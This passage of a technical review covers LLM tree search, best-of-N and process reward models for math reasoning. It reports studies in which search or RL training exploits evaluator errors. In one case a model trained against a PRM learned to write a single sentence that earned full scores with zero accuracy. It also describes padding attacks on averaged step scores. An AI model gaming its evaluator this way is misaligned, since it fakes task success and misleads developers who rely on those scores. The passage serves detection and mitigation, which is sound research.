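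The PRM also had to suit the language model. Snell and colleagues first trained one on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled collection of GPT-4 solutions, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, so for their main experiments they trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own rollouts.

Such a mismatch doesn't always make the evaluator useless. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 reached 74.0% accuracy when guided by a value model trained on Llama 2's solutions, and 72.7% when guided by its own ratings. Still, a test that uses an evaluator trained on another language model's solutions may underestimate what search can do.

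Beam search doesn't always fall behind best-of-N at large budgets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it was slightly behind with 64 solutions and slightly ahead with 256. Those differences are too small to establish the opposite pattern, but they make it risky to assume that Snell and colleagues' curves hold generally.

### Twenty-three sets of mathematics problems

Cinquin and colleagues tested a newer pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter PRM the Qwen team released for it. They averaged accuracy over 23 problem sets, from school arithmetic to the AIME competition.

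| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, four partial solutions kept | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% | 82 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |

The test favoured search by letting it generate more tokens than best-of-8. Beam search generated enough tokens per problem for about 20 independent solutions, and MCTS enough for about 87. Neither method beat best-of-8, and their differences from it were not statistically significant across the 23 sets.

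The average for MCTS depends heavily on one set. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS also had the best score on six sets, more than any other method. The table therefore suggests that MCTS made little difference on most sets while using about eleven times as much compute, not that it makes answers worse.

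At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems. A perfect evaluator could have gained seven points by choosing better among these eight.

Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions. They measured how well the scores correlated with whether the final answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets outside the PRM's training data. Beam search has to make decisions from the early scores, which are less reliable than the late ones that best-of-8 uses.

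Some of that decline is unavoidable. Early in a solution, the language model hasn't yet written the steps that will determine the answer, so even a perfect estimate of its chance of success would correlate less with the result. The fall from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore reflects both PRM errors and uncertainty about what the model will write next.

Other results suggest more directly that the PRM's step scores were inaccurate, since choosing from more candidates should help if the scores are accurate. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the compute used by greedy search but left accuracy at 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling candidates until a higher score no longer seems worth the extra compute, and it reached 71.4% at best.

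MCTS partly avoided this problem because this version completed every rollout and used the PRM's score only at the end. That probably helps explain why it ranked highest on average among the tree searches, but completing so many solutions also required a lot of compute.

### When the search rule causes the decline

A search can also get worse with a larger budget because it allocates it poorly. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (ICAPS 2026) tests this with Feng and colleagues' setup. The researchers trained Llama 2 and a value model on GSM8K and Game24, then compared AlphaZero-style search with their own method, ReSCALE, without changing either model.

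The researchers found that in trees where AlphaZero-style search had reached wrong answers, its selection rule, PUCT, had concentrated most visits on a few branches. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse. Because the program then picks the most visited branch, an early bias toward a bad step could become permanent.

ReSCALE divides the visits more evenly at the root, using a procedure called Sequential Halving. With eight candidate steps and 24 passes, for example, it gives each candidate one pass and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two passes each, and the best two of those get four each. ReSCALE also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution when it picks the initial candidates, and uses a different selection rule deeper in the tree.

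| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

AlphaZero-style search lost about three points of accuracy on GSM8K between the medium and large budgets, and ReSCALE didn't. Since both methods used the same value model, its errors can't be the only reason for the decline. In a separate GSM8K test, replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root cut ReSCALE's accuracy by 4.7%, while removing the Gumbel noise cut it by 1.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from how ReSCALE divided its simulations.

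The value model may still have contributed. If it scores an early step too high, PUCT sends more passes there, whereas Sequential Halving makes the program examine the alternatives before choosing. A better selection rule could therefore reduce the damage from the value model's errors without correcting them. This result would then be compatible with Snell and colleagues' explanation, although they studied beam search, which doesn't use PUCT.

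*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* provides weaker evidence that search beats independent sampling. It tested best-of-N only with 32 solutions. On Game24, best-of-N reached 54.1% with about 2,500 tokens, far below either search method at a similar token count. On GSM8K, it reached 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens, but Feng and colleagues had got 56.4% from ten samples of a similarly trained Llama 2 by adding up the scores for each answer. ReSCALE's best average on GSM8K is only two points higher than their result and takes at least 16 times as many tokens.

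### Older and smaller models

The main experiments here used language models that are small or old by current standards. They also measured cost in different ways.

| Study | Language model | Year of model's release | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 small | 2023 and 2019 | Tokens or model runs, without the evaluator |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | 2023 | Complete generations |
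| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 2024 | Tokens, not equalised |
| *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* | Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Tokens |

On GSM8K, the choice of language model mattered much more than the choice of search method. Llama 2 reached 58.4% with ReSCALE's largest budget. Qwen2.5-Math, with about the same number of parameters, reached 96.4% with best-of-8 in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. That score leaves little room for any search method to show an advantage.

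None of these language models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write long solutions in which it can correct its mistakes. The six-step example assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole attempt, which is less true of reasoning models. Their independent samples should therefore succeed more often, leaving less room for external search to improve the results. Their longer solutions also give a PRM many more steps to score, including false starts that the model later corrects. DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing its R1 reasoning model and abandoned it, though that effort also involved training.

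Independent sampling can be hard to beat, even for a reasoning model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compared s1, a model trained to imitate long reasoning, with best-of-N sampling that used a verifier. Best-of-N did better across a range of token budgets. The paper didn't test tree search, but its result means that a search built around a reasoning model should have to beat both the model's own single long answer and independent samples chosen by the same evaluator.

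## Checking whether search exploits the evaluator's errors

A larger search can return worse answers, as beam search did on easy questions in Snell and colleagues' tests. One possible cause is over-optimisation, in which the search keeps raising the evaluator's score while its answers stop improving or get worse. To detect this, developers have to compare the scores with actual correctness on problems with known answers, because the scores rise whether or not the answers improve.

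### Why the top score attracts errors

Suppose 1% of a language model's solutions contain a flaw that makes the evaluator rate them above all the others. A set of 8 solutions has an 8% chance of including at least one of these ($1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.08$). The chance rises to 47% for 64 solutions and 92% for 256. Best-of-N picks an overrated solution whenever the set contains one, so it is more likely to pick one from a larger set, even though the evaluator is just as accurate on each solution.

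Suppose also that half of the solutions are right and that the evaluator recognises the remaining 49% as wrong. Best-of-N then succeeds if the set has at least one right solution and no flawed one, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.49^N$:

| Solutions in the set | Chance of a flawed one | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 92% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

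An evaluator that misjudges one solution in a hundred can therefore be very useful at $N = 8$ but very harmful at $N = 256$. Tree search also scores many more texts than it returns. A beam search with 16 candidates per round scores 160 partial solutions in ten rounds. If each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed but scored too highly, about 80% of searches will include at least one such error.

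Ordinary random error doesn't cause such a collapse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score $s$ that equals the true quality $q$ plus independent noise $\varepsilon$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} .$$

When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality on average. The winner tends to be worse than its score, but choosing from a larger set still improves its expected quality. If accuracy falls as $N$ grows, the evaluator must be making a different kind of error, such as giving the very highest scores to candidates with a particular flaw.

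### The original over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect, which they describe as a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then used each smaller model to pick the best of $n$ responses, and the gold model to score the winners.

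The gold score first rose with $n$ and later fell. For best-of-$n$, it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the responses away from what the language model usually writes. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, it is 0.74 for 8 responses, 0.83 for 64, 0.66 for 1,000 and 0.16 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1,000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60,000$.

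Larger reward models and more training data both improved gold scores. A larger language model benefited less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$, and the gap between the two scores barely changed. These results are for whole responses to general instructions, and the gold scores themselves came from a learned model. They show the shape of the curve, but not where it peaks for a PRM that scores mathematics.

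The same rise and fall occurs when solutions are graded against an answer key. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 solutions per GSM8K problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. The reward model, from OpenAssistant, was trained on human preferences, so it was poorly suited to judging arithmetic. With a PRM trained on mathematics, accuracy may fall less or only at a larger $N$.

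### How pruning errors accumulate

Beam search can't return to a partial solution it has pruned, so pruning errors accumulate with each step. A partial solution is valid if the language model can still reach the right answer from it. If a valid partial solution survives each round of pruning with probability 0.95, it survives ten rounds 60% of the time and twenty rounds 36% of the time. Longer solutions therefore require a more accurate evaluator.

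In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate. They assume that a step unlike the PRM's training data appears among the candidates with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. When it does, the PRM scores the wrong candidate highest with probability at least $\rho$, and each such error lowers the chance of success by at least $\Delta$. The expected loss in the chance of success after $T$ rounds is therefore at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 for $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ and $\Delta$, the expected loss after ten rounds is at least ten percentage points.

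In a real example from a beam search on MATH, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative. A search that kept only one of these steps would have continued from the incorrect one.

Generating more candidates doesn't necessarily help, because the beam still keeps only a few, and the evaluator scores some of the added candidates too highly.

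### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling as the number of finished solutions, kept equal for both methods, grew from 1 to 32. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. Some searches used a value model trained on final answers, and others used a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The search generated eight next steps for each partial solution it kept.

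With one solution per GSM8K problem, the PRM-guided search's solve rate was over 20 percentage points higher than that of a single independent attempt. By 16 solutions per problem, the search had fallen behind independent sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, independent sampling overtook the value-guided search at only 4 solutions.

The table shows how far search leads or trails on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the last two rows, the researchers left Level 5, the hardest level, out of training.

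| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
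| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, search generally lost more on harder problems, the ones it is meant to help with. It also lost clearly more on unfamiliar problems when guided by the value model, and slightly more when guided by the PRM. The PRM's large deficits may be partly due to its training data, which Yu and colleagues found to be noisy and missing some labels.

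These numbers measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right. If only one of 32 independent solutions is right, the problem counts as solved, even though a user without the answer key may be unable to tell which one it is. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, for example, accuracy when the PRM chose among eight samples was seven points below coverage. Coverage therefore makes repeated sampling look better than it is compared with beam search, whose solutions are probably less varied. Coverage is the appropriate measure when unit tests or a proof checker can identify the right solution.

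The comparison also favors search because beam search, with eight candidates for every path it keeps, generates about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions. This exaggerates search's early lead and makes it more striking that search later fell behind.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined value-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates per step and failed to reach a right answer. They called it a generation failure if no candidate was valid at some step, and a selection failure if there were valid candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of all failures, depending on the problems and the language model. They didn't run this analysis for the PRM.

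However, the test for validity was lenient. A candidate counted as valid if any of its rollouts reached the right answer, with 4 rollouts per candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. With 64 candidates, each step on MATH had 1,024 attempts, so a problem that the language model solves once in a thousand tries could count as having a valid path. Some of the valid paths that the evaluator discarded were therefore unlikely to lead to the right answer. The researchers also found that selection failed most often when only a small share of the candidates were valid.

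### Stress tests of process reward models

A developer can also look for an evaluator's errors without running a search. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues did this with three tiers of tests, each putting more pressure on the PRM than the last. They tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and two PRMs from the AI developer Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The first tier changes a solution or its question and records how the score moves. A good PRM should ignore rewording but react strongly to false reasoning. These are the average changes for the two larger PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

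| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the rewording test. Qwen's PRM penalised false assumptions heavily on average, though many corrupted solutions kept high scores. The result for swapped questions is unclear because the researchers describe Skywork's PRM as reliably detecting the swap and Qwen's as mostly missing it, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen's. They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, which is too strong because Qwen's PRM gave sharply lower average scores after two of the changes.

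In the second tier, an optimiser with access to the PRM's internals searches for a string of tokens that raises the scores of flawed solutions. On eight flawed solutions that the optimiser hadn't seen, a 100-token string raised the smallest PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Search over a language model's own proposals would rarely produce such strings, so this tier is closer to a worst-case test. Eight solutions are also too few for precise estimates.

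The third tier trains a language model to maximise the PRM's score on problems from AIME. With Skywork's small PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The language model had learned to write only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that checks for errors does not give it a low score.

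To find out how much of the gain with Skywork's PRM came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could initially solve almost none of these problems, which left few correct solutions for the PRM to reward.

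Such results are one reason some developers don't train on PRM scores. Search is less likely than training to exploit an evaluator's errors, because it can only choose among texts the language model already writes. But a search could still favour a step that adds nothing over a useful one that might be wrong.

### What a collection of attacks can certify

Automated attacks tend to find many variants of one trick. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) therefore sorted attacks into a grid of 25 cells (five kinds of edit at five strengths) and kept the most damaging attack in each cell. They edited correct solutions and counted an edit as an exploit only if it made the final answer wrong and raised the PRM's overall score.

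The result depended heavily on how the program combined the step scores. On GSM8K, they found 44 exploits against Qwen's PRM when they averaged its step scores, with a largest gain of 0.294, and only one when they took the minimum. Nearly all the successful edits padded the solution with harmless extra steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, then adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ changes the average by

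$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Four steps averaging 0.7 and four added steps averaging 0.95 give an increase of 0.125. Added steps can't raise the minimum or the product.

Taking the minimum doesn't prevent every exploit. On MATH problems, there were still 19 exploits, compared with 41 for the average, though the largest raised the score by only 0.020. Many of the exploits against the average were small too. On GSM8K, 16.8% of problems had at least one exploit, but only 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. Another PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of exploits, but none raised the score by more than 0.005, which is too little to matter in most searches.

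Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells tested and repaired can limit the average severity and the fraction of cells with serious problems, but not the worst case, so it is an incomplete measure of safety. In their demonstration on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, repairing 96% of the cells still left one with 62% of the original maximum severity.

A worst-case guarantee requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from a tested one. If no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$, every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon + Lr$. Nobody knows how to establish $L$ or $r$ for edits to natural language, so the 25 cells are a useful catalogue of known weaknesses but don't prove that there are no others. The grid's main benefit is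 organisation, since random attacks with the same budget found exploits in slightly more cells.

### Weakening an exact checker

Most studies of evaluator errors can't check every output against the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that allowed this. Given a request that a set of access rules had allowed or blocked, a language model had to explain the decision by citing the features of the request that mattered. There were ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute exactly which features determined each decision. An exact checker rewarded an explanation for citing those features and penalised it for citing others.

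The researchers then weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version. Before training, they measured selection error, the probability that a checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
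| Looks only at the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing enough features, ignores extra ones | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Rewards citing the right features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |

The two checkers that ignored extra features caused the clearest over-optimisation. In one case, the model learned to cite nearly everything, which raised its score from the checker to 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The checker that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. The checker that used a language model as a judge and the one with a missing rule both ranked explanations nearly correctly, so neither did measurable harm, though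 the language-model judge was tested in only one run.

Checkers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that underrated them, after allowing for training steps that taught the model nothing. When the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, overrating was again worse, but the damage varied widely. The damage from rewarding sufficiency alone was 0.218 in the original setup and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats.

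This experiment concerns training rather than search, but best-of-N also depends on how an evaluator ranks candidates. Developers can therefore measure selection error before running a search. Overrated candidates deserve particular attention because those are the ones a search returns.

### A diagnostic procedure

Together, these studies suggest a practical test for a developer with a search program, an evaluator and some problems with known answers.

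1. **Plot the scores against the truth.** Run the search at several budgets, for example 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions per problem. At each budget, record the average score of the chosen solutions, their accuracy, and coverage. Do the same for independent samples chosen by the same evaluator. For best-of-N, one set of 256 samples is enough, because the developer can draw smaller sets from it.

2. **Repeat the test on unfamiliar problems.** Use subjects or difficulty levels that the evaluator's training left out, as Yu and colleagues did, and steps written by a different language model. An evaluator that works on school arithmetic may already be past its peak on competition problems.

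3. **Read the winners.** Compare the highest-scoring wrong solutions with ordinary right ones. Unusually short solutions, repeated checks, and steps that make no claim are warning signs. Rewording a winner, or adding empty steps to it, shows whether its score depends on style or length.

4. **Compare evaluators.** Score the winners with a second evaluator that the search didn't use. A large disagreement marks solutions that a person should check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because evaluators can share errors. Every exploit that Shihab and Afrin found against the averaged scores of Qwen's PRM also raised the RLHFlow PRM's score, though probably by very little.

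The curves from the first test help to separate different causes:

| As the budget grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Score and accuracy both rise | The evaluator is still finding better solutions |
| Score and coverage rise, accuracy is flat | Right solutions appear, but the evaluator doesn't pick them |
| Score rises, coverage and accuracy are flat | The language model finds no new right solutions, or the search prunes them early |
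| Score rises, accuracy falls | The search is probably selecting the evaluator's errors |

For problems in the third row, the developer can sample complete solutions without pruning. If some are right, the search was dropping valid paths. The search rule can also lower accuracy, as *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* found with PUCT, so it's worth trying another rule with the same evaluator before attributing the drop to the evaluator.

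### Combining several evaluators

If one evaluator overrates a flawed solution, another may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three evaluators give a flawed solution 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and a sound one 0.75, 0.70 and 0.72. The flawed solution has the higher mean, 0.75 to 0.72, but the sound one has the higher minimum, 0.70 to 0.40. Subtracting the variance of the scores from the mean also puts the sound solution ahead, 0.72 to 0.69.

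Averaging the evaluators' scores offers little protection because one very high score can outweigh the others. Taking the minimum works as long as at least one evaluator doesn't overrate the flawed reasoning, which is less likely if they all learned from the same data. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also points out that using several large evaluators takes more memory and computation. These methods come from work on training with reward models, so they still need testing in tree search.

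### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty with less computation. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical GSM8K solutions. The network predicts poorly on unusual texts, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

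| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar sets, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical solution worked best, which suggests that the reward model's scores made the selection worse. The penalty may also lead to a correct solution being rejected because it is unusual.

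Song and colleagues' search scores each step several times, randomly switching off parts of the PRM each time, and treats widely varying scores as a sign of uncertainty. In the MATH example above, the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the right one. The search then gives promising but uncertain steps more scoring passes before deciding which to extend. Generating one step took as long as about 18 PRM passes, so rescoring adds fairly little time.

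With the same amount of compute, their method beat best-of-N and beam search on MATH for several combinations of language model and PRM. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the scores are right on average once the search has taken enough of them. Rescoring therefore doesn't help when the PRM consistently overrates steps with a particular flaw. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) also uses uncertainty to decide which candidates a beam search prunes and how many next steps each remaining candidate gets.

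### Relying less on the ranking

A wider beam makes a valid path more likely to survive when the evaluator scores it too low. If keeping more partial solutions raises the path's chance of surviving each step from 95% to 99%, its chance of surviving ten steps rises from about 60% to 90%. Yu and colleagues found that wider beams brought selection closer to perfect, but a large gap remained even when the beam kept 16 partial solutions.

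The researchers also tried choosing survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive. On the unfamiliar problems, the share of selection rounds that kept at least one valid path rose by up to 11.8 percentage points. The most random setting worked about as well as any. If scores run from 0 to 1, that setting makes the top candidate at most about 10% more likely to be drawn than the bottom one. Nearly random choice therefore kept a valid path more often than taking the top eight, perhaps because the top eight tend to be alike. Replacing the value model's score for a partial solution with its score for one completed rollout had a smaller effect, a gain of 1.7 to 6.0 points. They didn't test whether either change produced more correct final answers.

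Best-of-N has a similar variant, soft best-of-N, which picks solution $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$. It almost always picks the top-scoring solution when $\beta$ is large and picks nearly at random when $\beta$ is small. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this method as a way to limit over-optimisation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on robot-control models, soft best-of-N raised safe task completion with 75 candidates from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of simulated error. No single $\beta$ was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of error.

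The program can also rely less on the evaluator by taking a vote over the finished solutions to choose the final answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a beam search with such a vote among its baselines. But a vote can't restore an answer that the search has already pruned.

### Repairing the evaluator

Shihab and Afrin trained Qwen's PRM on the exploits they had found and then attacked it again on different problems. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The PRM also became better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, though its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Training on randomly generated attacks worked at least as well as training on the organised collection. All the exploits used in training involved padding with false checks, so the experiment can't show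 whether the PRM would resist other kinds.

A developer who can't repair the evaluator can still limit the search to the budget at which accuracy peaked in testing. In the example with the 1% flaw, that is about six solutions. But the right limit for one kind of problem may be too high for another. With 32 solutions, Yu and colleagues' value-guided search trailed independent sampling by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems, but by 33 points on the hardest ones when it hadn't been trained on them.

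## Training on search results

Limiting a search keeps it from exploiting the evaluator's errors but does not correct them. AlphaZero corrected its evaluator's errors during training by repeatedly searching, imitating the search results and learning from the outcomes of games. Several research groups have adapted this training loop to written reasoning, often to produce a language model that answers better without search.

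### The loop with an answer key

A typical round works like this:

1. The developer collects problems with known answers.
2. A program searches each problem, using the current language model and evaluator, and stores the tree.
3. The program compares every final answer in the tree with the answer key.
4. The language model trains on the solutions that reached the right answer.
5. The evaluator trains on step values that the program works out from the checked tree.
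6. The next round starts with the two updated models.

A search tree can give more precise feedback than a set of separate solutions. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, explain that ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, whereas AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn. This advantage depends on the search's value estimates being roughly right.

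Scoring errors also matter more in training than in search. Wei and colleagues distinguish scores that guide one search from scores used to change a model's parameters. An overrated step can spoil a single answer in a search, but a language model trained on that step will tend to write more steps like it.

Training on search results also gives a reasoning model less to learn from than self-play does. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did and its games stayed difficult. A set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder, and a problem that the search never solves adds no correct solutions to the training data. Feng and colleagues ran only one round of this training, but later projects ran two, three or four.

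### ReST-MCTS: values from the finished tree

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, train their evaluator on values that combine correctness with progress. A step counts as correct if some path through it in the tree reaches the known answer. Let $v_{k-1}$ be the value before step $k$, and $m_k$ the smallest number of further steps that leads to the right answer. The value after the step is

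$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1} + w_k,\ 0), \qquad w_k = \pm\frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1},$$

with a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for an incorrect one. The value starts at $v_0 = 0$. An incorrect step makes no progress, so $m_k$ stays the same as before it.

In the pen problem, three pens cost £2 and the question is what twelve cost. Suppose the tree contains a three-step solution: four groups of three, £2 per group, £8 in total. The values after its steps are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If another path starts with "Twelve pens cost 12 × £2 = £24" and no continuation reaches £8, that step gets $0 - 1/4$, which the formula raises to 0. But if one continuation corrects the mistake and reaches £8 in three more steps, the same false statement counts as correct and gets 1/4, not far below the 1/3 for the sound first step.

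The labels therefore have the same weakness as hard rollout labels. They also reflect how many steps remain, so the 0.33 given to the first step of a flawless three-step solution does not mean it has a one-in-three chance of success.

The first evaluator for science problems started from 11,554 questions with written solutions. A weak language model wrote alternative steps, and the researchers counted them all as wrong without checking them. After that, the researchers used the answer key to decide which steps in the tree counted as correct and which solutions to train the language model on. They sometimes used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the key.

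The experiments consisted of two rounds on three language models. The averages below cover MATH, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and CEval-Hard (hard questions from a Chinese exam benchmark).

| Language model | Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Average | 24.8% | 27.6% | 29.0% |
| | MATH | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Average | 22.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
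| | MATH | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| SciGLM 6B | Average | 33.6% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| | MATH | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% |

Each model's average rose in both rounds, but two of the three ended up scoring lower on MATH than before training, even though the training questions were mainly mathematical. Llama's gain is also less impressive given that a few worked examples in the prompt had already given it an average of 29.0% without training.

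ReST-EM is a more informative comparison because it samples solutions without a search and keeps those with the right answer. After two rounds, training on search results gave average scores 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than ReST-EM, so the tree search seems to have helped more than filtering by answer alone. The evaluator also improved. On MATH, the first-round version didn't consistently beat a majority vote with the same number of tokens, but a later version reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote.

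Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works on tasks without a ground truth, such as dialogue. The program needs a known correct answer to determine which branches to reward.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses the tree to produce comparisons between steps. The labels combine a check of the final answer with the language model's own evaluation of each step. They therefore depend partly on whether the answer is correct and partly on the model's evaluation, which may be wrong.

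### AlphaMath and rStar-Math

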